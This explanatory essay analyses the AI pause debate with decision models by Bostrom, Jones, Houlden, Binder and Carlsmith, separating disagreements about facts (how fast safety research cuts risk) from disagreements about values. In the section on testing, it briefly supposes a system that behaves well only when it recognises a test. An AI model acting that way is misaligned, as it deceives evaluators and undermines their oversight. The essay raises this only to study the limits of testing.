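# Values and beliefs in the AI pause debate: how much risk a year of delay removes, and why disputants mistake one kind of disagreement for the other

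## What a verdict to pause or proceed is made of

The AI pause debate is about whether companies and governments should delay the most advanced artificial intelligence, and for how long. It usually concerns superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at practically every intellectual task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it, want a worldwide ban on developing it. Some people want to build it as fast as possible, and many others would accept months or years of delay if safety researchers could use the time. A pause verdict is a judgement that developers should delay advanced AI, or should proceed with it, over a stated period. The period matters because someone who would welcome six more months of delay may think twenty more years a disaster.

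Every verdict to pause or proceed includes a factual estimate of how much less dangerous advanced AI would become if its builders took another year over it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls the productivity of safety research the "one number that nobody knows", and proposals to slow AI down depend on it. Some disagreements over pausing are ethical, but a disagreement about this estimate is easily mistaken for an ethical one. Someone who wants to proceed can then seem impatient or careless of future generations, while someone who wants to wait can seem timid or indifferent to sick people whom better medicine might have saved.

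### The basic comparison

The catastrophe probability is the chance that launching advanced AI at a given time ends in disaster, and p₀ is that chance for a launch today. Writers differ on what counts as disaster. Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, means human extinction, so two people who both say "20 percent" may have different events in mind. Bostrom concedes that a single launch is a simplification, since advanced AI may arrive through many small releases.

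The safety return to delay is the number of percentage points by which a given period of delay would lower the probability of catastrophe. If a launch today carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a launch next year would carry 17 percent, the return to a year's delay is three points. Delay lowers the risk only if researchers use the time to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (the problem known as alignment), to work out what happens inside the systems, and to test them. Gan points out that AI systems already in use pose some danger every month, so a pause in which safety research achieves nothing only prolongs exposure to that danger. The return can even be negative. Bostrom notes that a pause might push development towards less scrupulous companies or states, or let computing power accumulate so that capabilities leap when the pause ends.

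The risk that a delay removes has to be weighed against the harm the delay does. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom counts these deaths against waiting because a well-behaved superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation, who may get a more skilful surgeon by waiting a year but may not live that long. Delay also postpones other benefits of advanced AI, such as greater wealth or an end to much ordinary suffering, and prolongs the time the world faces engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers without the help that safe superintelligence could give.

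A year of delay is worthwhile to a given person when its safety return exceeds their break-even reduction, the smallest safety return that would justify the delay. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) gives a rough estimate of this threshold. Around 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. Even if superintelligence abolished both risks, he reasons, a year of delay would need to remove only between 0.1 and 1 percentage point of AI risk to be worthwhile.

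The arithmetic behind such a figure is short. Take someone who wants as many people now alive as possible to reach a good future with superintelligence. Let m be the share of people who die in a year. A launch today gets a fraction 1 − p₀ of them there, on average. A launch next year gets (1 − m) × (1 − p₀ + the safety return). The two are equal when

safety return = m × (1 − p₀) / (1 − m).

With m at 0.75 percent, the break-even reduction is 0.72 percentage points for someone who puts p₀ at 5 percent and 0.38 percentage points for someone who puts it at 50 percent. The second person's figure is lower because a death during the wait deprives the victim of a long future only if the launch would have gone well. The formula ignores the value of the year spent waiting, which is small compared with centuries of extra life.

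Bostrom sets m, the yearly risk of death, at a constant 2.5 percent, which fits an average of 40 remaining years of life. But deaths cluster in old age, so his figure is more than three times the share of people who will actually die next year, and it raises the break-even reduction for a one-year delay by about the same factor. For a short pause, the observed death rate is the better guide. Break-even also varies between people who share the same ethics and beliefs about AI, because an 85-year-old is more likely to die during a year's wait than a 20-year-old.

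### Why the level of risk does not settle the matter

The case for waiting depends on how fast the probability of catastrophe falls, not on how high it is. Carlsmith gives the extreme case of an initial risk of 99 percent, where the timing still depends roughly on how fast the risk falls. Yet people in this debate often trade estimates of the probability itself, as if a high number meant "pause" and a low number "proceed".

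Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent should still proceed if they think delay would change nothing, because a pause would then have all the downsides of waiting and add no safety. Someone who puts the risk at only 5 percent should wait if they think a year of work would remove two percentage points, well above the 0.72 needed.

The natural objection that nobody should launch anything with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone is about whether to launch at all, which is a separate question from whether to wait another year. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so a launch raises average life expectancy whenever the risk of extinction is below about 97 percent. Many readers will reject his assumptions or the goal of maximising life expectancy. They may then prefer never to launch, but their reason will not be that another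 year makes launching safer.

Level and slope are still connected, which is partly why people confuse them. The link is the safety progress rate, r, the proportional yearly rate at which the probability of catastrophe falls while launch is delayed. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of delay lowers the risk by five percentage points for someone who starts at 50 percent and by half a point for someone who starts at 5 percent. The level therefore predicts the verdict among people who agree on r, but not among people who disagree on it, as the table shows for those who care only about getting people now alive safely past the launch.

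| Catastrophe probability today | Expected safety return to one year | Break-even reduction | Verdict on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 0.38 points | Proceed |
| 5% | 2 points | 0.72 points | Delay |
| 50% | 5 points (r = 10%) | 0.38 points | Delay |
| 5% | 0.5 points (r = 10%) | 0.72 points | Proceed |

The second row requires a lot of optimism about research, since removing two of five percentage points is a 40 percent cut in a single year. The required cut is proportionally larger when the risk is lower. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who talk as though a pause were worthwhile at a risk of 1 percent or less, whatever the rate of safety progress. For someone counting only the deaths of existing people, a one-year delay at 1 percent risk would have to remove about three quarters of that risk to be worthwhile. Bostrom derives a formula for how long it is optimal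 to keep waiting as the risk falls.

### How values move the break-even reduction

All these figures depend on three value assumptions: no preference for sooner over later, no special dislike of gambles, and concern only for people now alive. Changing any of them changes how much risk a year of delay must remove to be worthwhile, but not how much it actually removes.

The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a person gives less weight to benefits because they come later. In Bostrom's basic model, impatient people want superintelligence later, because discounting greatly reduces the value of the centuries of life that a successful launch would add but barely affects the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would take away. The effect reverses if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, because an impatient person then objects more to each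 year spent without it. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 50 percent and the death rate is today's. If years after launch are no better than present ones, a 3 percent discount rate moves the break-even reduction in risk from about 0.3 points to below zero, so waiting would be worthwhile even if it did not reduce the risk. If they are ten times as good, the same discount rate raises the break-even reduction from about 0.4 points to 1.6. Discounting can therefore favor either delay or proceeding, so the charge "You only want to go ahead because you discount the future" may have the effect backwards.

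Risk aversion, γ, measures how strongly a person prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average result. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. He uses a γ of 0.26, a typical value from health economics, which makes a life of 1,400 years worth about 14 times a life of 40 years instead of 35 times. Because risk aversion reduces the value of a much longer life relative to the life a person already has, it lowers the break-even reduction and favours longer waits, though in Bostrom's results the change is moderate.

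The verdict also depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only people who already exist count, and the main harm of a delay is that some of them die during it. On an impersonal view, possible future people count as well, so losing the long-run future is a very large loss, and one year's deaths, though terrible, matter little by comparison. The harm of waiting is then mostly the chance that some other catastrophe ends civilisation in the meantime. At Carlsmith's figure of 0.1 percent a year for that chance, the break-even reduction in risk falls to roughly a tenth of a percentage point or less. A year's delay easily achieves that if safety research works. If it doesn't, someone with an impersonal view also has reason to proceed, because waiting runs other risks without making AI safer.

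Bostrom had taken an extreme impersonal view long before his 2026 paper. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Spread evenly, a year of delay would break even if it cut risk by less than a ten-millionth of a point. This figure gives all possible future lives equal weight, applies no discount for time, and treats delay as a small loss from a future that could last billions of years. It leaves out any danger that builds up during the wait. If waiting added Carlsmith's 0.1 percent a year, about ten years would cancel the whole one-point reduction. So even here, where values seem to settle the question, the acceptable delay could be millions of years or about a decade, depending on a factual assumption about how dangerous it is to wait.

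### Two ways to misread a disagreement

A belief gap is a disagreement about facts, in this case about how much risk a delay removes. A value gap is a disagreement about what matters and how much, for example over discounting, risk aversion or whose lives count. People in the debate can mistake either one for the other.

Suppose two people hold the person-affecting view and put today's risk at 5 percent, but one thinks a year of delay would remove two percentage points and the other thinks it would remove a tenth of a point. They will reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how much delay would help. If each mistakes this for a difference in values and concludes that the other doesn't care enough about extinction or about the dying, they will argue over ethics they share. Evidence about the progress of safety research could change their minds, but neither will look for it.

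People can also mistake a disagreement about values for one about facts. Suppose two people agree that a year's delay would remove 0.4 points of risk. One takes the impersonal view and needs a reduction of 0.1 points to justify the delay, while the other counts only existing people and needs 0.7. Exchanging studies of alignment research won't bring them closer, because they already agree on how much risk the delay would remove.

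These confusions have practical consequences in 2026, when people inside the AI companies have begun to act together on the pace of development. On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but they did not ask for an immediate pause. Beatrice Nolan (2026) also reported the absence of such a request in Fortune, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist,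 Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), misreported the request for the means to slow development as a verdict that development should slow.

The signatories did not share a verdict. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026) preserves 70 of their public comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give "much-needed time". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". That remark is too short to show whether Bennett is indifferent to the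 170,000 daily deaths, doubts that AI would prevent many of them soon, or expects slowing down to improve safety so much that the deaths matter little by comparison.

Occasionally someone gives the reason for their verdict. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a commenter called Nick who used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, would have changed nothing. Nick had since been shocked by how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers, and now thought that six more months might decide the outcome. In the remark, he raises his estimate of what a month of research can do but expresses no new concern for future people or greater patience.

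## What timing models say about safety progress and delay

Nick changed his mind because he changed his estimate of what a few months of research can do. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of whether to launch advanced AI or wait, and these models differ most in how they treat that estimate. In some, waiting cannot make AI safer, while in others the modeller picks a rate of safety progress and uses it to calculate how long to wait.

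### Models in which waiting adds no safety

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, each year the AI runs raises consumption per person by 10 percent and carries the same small chance of human extinction, δ. Society chooses how many years to run it and takes the whole risk at once. If society survives, consumption stays at the new level forever.

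Another year is worthwhile while the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Jones expresses the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, v. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. If g is the growth rate, society should stop when

v = g / δ.

If the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, so society should run it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

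How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with γ, which applies to consumption in Jones's model and to length of life in Bostrom's. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. People must then become 55 times richer before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and exposes them to a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. A 57 percent rise in consumption is then enough, so society stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4 percent risk.

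At γ = 2, wellbeing also has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is for an American now, so a single gamble for infinite wealth is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below 1 in 7. At γ = 1 there is no ceiling, so the gamble would be worth taking at any risk short of certain extinction.

Facts still affect the answer, because if the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5, below today's v of 6, and society should not run the AI even at γ = 1. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up". In the model, the yearly risk stays the same however long society waits to switch the AI on, so a temporary pause has no purpose. Two people who agree about growth and risk can disagree only because of their values. An economist who saw the pause debate through this model would have to attribute a cautious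 verdict to a high estimate of the danger or a strong dislike of gambling, because the model cannot represent the belief that a year of research would lower the risk.

Jones found one large exception to the caution that comes with γ = 2. If AI also lengthens people's lives, large risks can become acceptable, because that benefit, like the loss, is in years of life and does not shrink in value as people get richer. Bostrom's models, which count years of life and leave out money, start from this case.

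### Safety bought with time or money

Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends Jones's model so that a pause can make AI safer. It also lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year without AI, so less is lost by waiting. In one exercise, AI would bring 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and a six-month pause would lower that yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9 percent. In the best case it raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent; where it lowers that value, the loss is around 0.4 percent.

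In Jones's model a high γ makes people cautious, yet in Houlden's exercise it counts against the pause. People with a high γ plan to run the AI only briefly, so they gain little from making each year of it safer, whereas people with a low γ would face the yearly risk for decades. A strong dislike of gambling can therefore be a reason to use AI less without being a reason to delay it.

Houlden then assumed that each year of pause cuts the yearly risk by about 10 or 20 percent, and looked for the best pause length. At the slower rate, a 5-year pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. He first concluded that hardly any combination of assumptions justified pausing. In August 2025 he reported that his code had mistakenly settled on the best option nearby instead of the best one overall. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses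 that the original had missed, so his first conclusion is unreliable.

Spending, as well as delay, can reduce the risk from AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks what share of national income should be spent on making it less dangerous. He starts from a 1 percent chance of extinction over the next decade. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that Americans should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year, even if they care only about people now alive.

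The best amount is zero, however, when

ξ × T × WTP < 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and WTP is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, as a multiple of a year's GDP. Jones's starting figures give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold. If safety spending were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero, as it would be if the risk were ten times smaller. In 10 million simulations with varied figures, 33.1 percent gave a budget of zero. That share fell to 15 percent when Jones also counted the welfare of one future generation as large as the present one. So someone who wants to spend nothing on AI safety may value human life as highly as someone who wants to spend a sixth of GDP, but doubt that the money would achieve anything.

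Safety can also depend on wealth. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which societies become willing to pay for protection only once they are rich enough. Faster growth can then shorten the dangerous period, so a delay that slows growth could reduce safety overall, even if safety researchers used the time well.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) leaves money out. As Bostrom summarises it, the model weighs the background risk that builds up during a wait against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Suppose that until a safe launch the world has a constant yearly chance h of being destroyed by something other than AI. Let p be the catastrophe probability, falling at the safety progress rate r. The chance that humanity survives a wait of t years and then launches safely is

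e^(−ht) × (1 − p).

Here p is the probability that launching AI causes a catastrophe, r is the proportional rate at which safety work reduces p, and h is the rate of background risk. Waiting a little longer adds safety at the rate r × p and loses h × (1 − p) to background risk. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, which happens when p = h / (h + r).

For example, if h is 0.1 percent a year and r is 0.1, the right time to launch is when the probability of catastrophe has fallen to about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes 30 years. A government that cared only about its own survival, and expected a 1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed, would launch at 9 percent, after about 8 years. If r is zero, the formula gives a threshold of 1, so humanity should launch immediately unless catastrophe is certain.

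### Bostrom's basic model, step by step

Bostrom's basic model has the same structure, but the loss from waiting is the ordinary deaths of people now alive. Before launch, people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 percent. After a successful launch the rate drops to m₁ = 1/1400, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old, and a failed launch kills everyone. The catastrophe probability starts at p₀ and falls to p₀e^(−rt) after t years.

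The rate r is continuous, like interest that compounds at every moment. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk in a year, then r = −ln(1 − g). This makes r almost equal to g when progress is slow, but much larger when progress is fast. Removing 10 percent of the remaining risk in a year gives an r of 0.105, and removing 99 percent gives an r of 4.6.

A person can expect two stretches of life. The years before launch come to (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ on average. The person is still alive at launch with probability e^(−m₀t), the launch succeeds with probability 1 − p₀e^(−rt), and success brings another 1/m₁ = 1,400 years. Altogether, the number of years a person can expect is

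E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

To find the best t, compare what a little more waiting gains and loses. Write p for the catastrophe probability at that moment. Waiting increases E as long as

r × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p).

Here r × p is the risk that research removes, and m₁ is the small value of the time spent waiting. Deaths during the wait count against it, but only to the extent that the launch would have succeeded. At a catastrophe probability of 20 percent, these deaths come to 2 percentage points a year. After subtracting m₁, research must remove about 1.9 points of risk a year to justify waiting.

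The two sides are equal when the catastrophe probability has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

and the time it takes to get there is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ].

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough, and the best delay is zero.

The table shows how the best delay changes with r when every value judgement and the starting risk of 20 percent stay the same. It also gives the risk at launch, meaning the catastrophe probability that remains when the wait ends.

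| Safety progress rate (r) | Risk removed by the first year of delay | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 points | 0 years | 20% |
| 0.15 | 2.8 points | 2.4 years | 13.9% |
| 0.3 | 5.2 points | 3.3 years | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.9 points | 2.9 years | 4.6% |
| 2 | 17.3 points | 1.4 years | 1.2% |

All five rows could describe people with the same values. Someone who puts r at 0.05 wants to launch today, while someone who puts it at 0.3 wants to wait more than three years. The verdict changes from "proceed" to "delay" at an r of about 0.096, so two people with the same values could disagree about whether to delay because one thinks research removes 8 percent of the remaining risk each year and the other thinks 11 percent.

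The delay is short at both ends of the table, for opposite reasons. When r is 0.05, research is too slow to make up for the deaths during the wait. When r is 2, research removes almost all the risk in 1.4 years, and reducing the rest would not justify more deaths. The delay is longest, at 3.3 years, when r is about 0.28. A demand for a short pause is therefore poor evidence of pessimism about safety research. Someone who puts r at 0.15 and someone who puts it at 0.77 would both wait 2.4 years, although the first would then launch at a risk of 14 percent and the second at 3 percent.

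The best delay also depends on the starting risk. In Bostrom's table, if research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is zero at a starting risk of 5 percent, 8 months at 20 percent and 9.4 years at 50 percent. At a starting risk of 1 percent, immediate launch is best unless research removes about 99 percent of the remaining risk each year, and even then the best delay is under two months.

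The mortality rate, like r, is a factual input. With the observed death rate of 0.75 percent instead of Bostrom's 2.5, a one-year delay from a starting risk of 20 percent breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.6 percentage points, so a year's wait would be worthwhile even in the first row of the table. For waits of a decade or more, 0.75 percent would be too low, because the people now alive would grow older and die at a higher rate.

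### When launching is never worthwhile

Bostrom's model gives no launch date in one case, when the risk is above about 97 percent and r is exactly zero. Launching today is then worse than doing without superintelligence, and waiting never improves the odds, so people should never launch.

In the basic model, never launching is no longer the best choice if safety research makes any progress at all. At a starting risk of 99 percent, research that eliminates only 0.1 percent of the remaining risk each year gives a best delay of 58.1 years. The risk at launch would still be 93 percent, and about three quarters of the people now alive would have died by then. The survivors would still choose to launch, because a 7 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives them a higher life expectancy than the 40 years they would otherwise have left on average. Many people would see this as a reason to reject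 average life expectancy as the goal. In practice, a 58-year wait is hard to distinguish from a refusal to launch, even though the reasoning behind it is about timing.

### A reader's correction and recalculation

When Bostrom posted the paper on the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter programmed the basic model and reported a small error in the table of delays. One entry does disagree with the formula. For a starting risk of 95 percent and research that removes 1 percent of it a year, the table gives a delay of 14.3 years, the same as in the neighbouring column for 80 percent, but the formula gives 31.4 years. The mistake doesn't affect the general patterns, but it makes the delay for someone very pessimistic look less than half as long as it should be.

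The commenter also tested how much the results depend on counting only existing people, assuming that those people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. The commenter used what they called a crude method: they found the best launch date for existing people, then postponed it until those people's life expectancy had dropped by that amount.

Accepting a lower life expectancy can allow a much longer delay. If the starting risk is 50 percent and research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, the basic model gives a delay of 8.8 years, a risk at launch of 32 percent and a life expectancy of 774 years. Giving up a tenth of that life expectancy extends the delay to nearly 22 years and halves the risk at launch to 16 percent. If the starting risk is 20 percent and research reduces it at the same rate, the basic model gives no delay,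 but giving up a tenth of life expectancy allows a delay of seven and a half years.

This shows that a modest concern for future people can change the date a great deal, but only because research keeps making AI safer in the meantime. The method converts the whole sacrifice into delay, whether or not delay helps. If r were zero, waiting would not make AI any safer, so existing people would lose a tenth of their life expectancy and future generations would face the same risk, only later. People who accept the commenter's ethics would still need to estimate r to know whether to make the sacrifice.

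### Progress that comes in bursts

A constant r simplifies the mathematics but is unlikely to be accurate. Bostrom's more elaborate model has two phases, divided at the moment when developers have a superintelligent system they could release. Before then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the superintelligent one will be like. Afterwards they can study it directly, run it under restrictions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at this point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

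In Bostrom's scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then 25 percent a year for one year, then 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The first 1.3 years remove almost half of the risk. The delays in these scenarios are not directly comparable with those in the table above, because here Bostrom includes moderate discounting and risk aversion and makes life after launch twice as good as life now.

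If such a system existed today and later progress ran at 5 percent a year, the best pause would be 0.3 years at a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent or more. Each pause ends exactly when Bostrom assumes that progress slows. In his model it is best to wait while research is fast and launch when it slows down, so the schedule he chose almost directly determines the length of the pause. Someone who expected the fast progress to last three years instead of 1.3 would get a longer pause without any change in values.

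Bostrom's advice to reach superintelligence quickly and then pause before releasing it, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is based on the same schedule. Suppose the system is five years away, the starting risk is 20 percent, and research removes 5 percent of the risk a year until the system exists. If nobody can speed up development, the best plan is to pause for 9.4 months at the end of the five years. If developers could have the system immediately, the best plan would be to build it now and pause for 1.3 years. They would launch about four and a half years earlier, at a risk of 10.5 percent instead of 9.4 percent.

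That looks good for people now alive, but it depends on the burst of safety progress being just as large when the system arrives early. Researchers may need those five years to develop the methods that would let them learn from the real system. If so, hurrying would make the later pause less productive. Someone who wants to hurry and someone who wants to slow down now could both want a pause before release and disagree only about whether researchers need those years first.

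Bostrom also lets the death rate change when the system becomes available. Near-superintelligent AI might make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. If it doubled the death rate, the best pause at a starting risk of 20 percent would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If medicine almost eliminated death beforehand, the pause would stay at 1.3 years, because the fast safety progress would be over by then. At a starting risk of 50 percent, however, the pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, because enough risk would remain for slower research to remove.

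### Waiting in order to find out

People can also use time to learn how dangerous a system is, even if the system gets no safer. In Bostrom's testing model, the initial probability of catastrophe is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Research reduces the risk on the same schedule as before, and developers test the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The probability that the system fails a test equals its current risk of catastrophe.

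After each result, the developers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose they think a system's risk is equally likely to be 20 percent or 80 percent. A system with the lower risk passes 80 percent of the time and one with the higher risk 20 percent, so a single pass makes the lower risk four times as likely as the higher. But if the possible risks are 10 and 20 percent, a pass changes the odds only from 1:1 to 9:8. Tests of this kind can expose a very dangerous system, but they provide little evidence about whether a fairly safe one is safe enough.

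When developers can run tests, they do best to decide whether to launch or wait based on the results so far, rather than fix a launch date in advance. This can make the average wait longer or shorter. If later progress runs at 5 percent a year, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 percent to 20.6. If it runs at 10 percent, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.23 and raises the average risk from 15.4 percent to 16.9. Testing is beneficial in both cases because developers can release systems that pass and hold back those that fail.

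Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results change what they do. The calculation also holds only if dangerous systems fail tests as often as their true risk implies. A system that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass too often, and its developers would become unjustifiably more confident. Someone who suspects this could agree with Bostrom about how fast research reduces the risk and still expect much less from a year of testing.

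### One launch, one decision-maker and an assumed rate

All these calculations assume that one person controls a single launch date. Bostrom thinks the main trade-offs would remain under a gradual release, but a gradual release also changes how people learn. If developers discover faults mainly by deploying weaker systems, a pause that stops them from doing so could lower r.

Nobody has sole control of the date. Bostrom discusses a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he estimates current leads at a few months, too short for most of the delays in the table. A government could impose a longer moratorium, though work might then move to the military or abroad. An international ban would leave fewer places for development to continue but might become permanent.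 Because pauses of the same length could have different safety returns, a person might sensibly support one and oppose another. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

In the basic model, the planned launch date stays the same as time passes. The best time to launch depends on the current probability of catastrophe, which falls as research proceeds, so someone who repeats the calculation one year into a three-year wait will find two years left. Real institutions may be less consistent. Bostrom warns that people may balk each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, or that each new group of decision-makers may find its own reasons to wait.

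The most important limitation is that the modeller chooses r. None of these models contains evidence about how fast safety research reduces the risk. With the same starting risk of 20 percent, if people wait 3.3 years because they believe r is 0.3, but it is really 0.05, they lose 46 years of life expectancy compared with launching immediately. If they launch immediately because they believe r is 0.05, but it is really 0.3, they lose 77 years.

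Someone who is unsure of r can compare the average rate of progress they expect with the rate needed to justify waiting. If they think 0.05 and 0.3 are equally likely, they should expect research to remove risk at an average of 3.5 points a year at the outset. This is well above the 1.9 needed, so they should begin by waiting, even though an r of 0.05 would favour an immediate launch. If the wait also reveals which rate is correct, they can stop waiting as soon as they learn that progress is slow.

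## Why the same verdict can come from different values or different beliefs

People can use their discount rate and their estimate of r to work out when they should want a launch. But an outsider who hears only the date they prefer can't infer their estimate of r, because impatience can affect that date in the same way as confidence in safety research.

### Adding impatience to the formula

Bostrom brings in the discount rate, ρ, by giving each year of life less weight the later it comes. The rest of his basic model stays the same, with m₀ and m₁ as the death rates before and after launch and p as the catastrophe probability. Waiting a little longer is then worthwhile as long as

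(r + ρ) × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p).

Without discounting, the first term was r × p, the risk that research removes. Discounting adds ρ × p. Waiting a year gives people another year of their present lives and delays life after launch by a year. To someone who discounts, these two effects roughly cancel if the launch will succeed. If the launch will fail, which has probability p, there is no later life to delay, so the extra year is a gain.

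The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + ρ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

and the risk at launch is

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r).

(One intermediate line in Bostrom's appendix has the wrong sign in an exponent, but his final formula is right.)

In the formula for p*, ρ and r appear only as a sum, so someone whose ρ is 0.01 higher and whose r is 0.01 lower would stop waiting at the same risk. The choice between launching now and waiting also depends only on the sum, because waiting is worthwhile whenever today's risk is above p*. If today's risk is 20 percent, people should wait when ρ + r is more than about 0.096 and launch now when it is less.

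Three people all put today's risk at 20 percent. Ana does not discount the future and puts r at 0.05. Ben does not discount it either, but puts r at 0.15. Cleo agrees with Ana about r but discounts the future at 10 percent a year. The table shows how much risk each thinks research is removing at the start, and how much it would have to remove to justify waiting.

| | ρ | r | Risk removed per year | Break-even reduction per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
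|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.05 | 1.0 points | 1.9 points | 0 years | 20% |
| Ben | 0 | 0.15 | 3.0 points | 1.9 points | 2.4 years | 13.9% |
| Cleo | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.0 points | just below 0 | 7.3 years | 13.9% |

Ben and Cleo both reject an immediate launch, and both would accept one at a risk of 13.9 percent. Ana disagrees with Ben because he expects three times as much from research as she does, which is a difference in beliefs. Her disagreement with Cleo is about values, since Cleo expects no more from research than Ana does but would delay the launch for a smaller reduction in risk. Ana would be wrong to assume that Ben is more patient or more cautious than she is.

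Ben and Cleo differ only in the length of the wait. He thinks the risk will reach 13.9 percent in 2.4 years, while she thinks it will take 7.3. If each person gave the starting risk, the risk at launch and the wait, someone who trusted the rest of the model could calculate r from how fast the risk falls and then solve for ρ. Luke Bennett, the Anthropic employee who saw nothing to lose from slowing down together, gave none of these numbers.

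Ben and Cleo would also react differently if they both learned that alignment work had stalled for good, so that r was zero. Ben would want to launch at once, because more people would die while they waited and the launch would be no safer. Cleo would want never to launch, because at her discount rate the 40 years that people can expect without superintelligence are worth 8.0 years of undiscounted life, while an 80 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 7.9.

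Cleo's discount rate is twice the highest in Bostrom's tables. With Ana's view of research, the best delay would be about seven months at Bostrom's highest rate, 5 percent, and zero at his medium rate, 3 percent.

### What goes into an acceptable risk

People often state their position as a level of risk they would accept, as if that depended only on their values. The next table shows the highest catastrophe probability at which a person would launch immediately, calculated from the formula for p*.

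| Safety progress rate (r) | No discounting | ρ = 3% | ρ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 44.2% | 19.4% |
| 0.05 | 32.4% | 23.1% | 13.9% |
| 0.15 | 13.9% | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 6.8% | 5.7% |

In the column without discounting, everyone has the same values, yet the acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 7.5 percent as people become more hopeful about research. Someone who would accept only a small risk may therefore be an optimist who prefers to wait because they expect the odds to be much better soon. Discounting greatly changes the acceptable risk for people who think research achieves nothing, but barely changes it for people who put r at 0.3.

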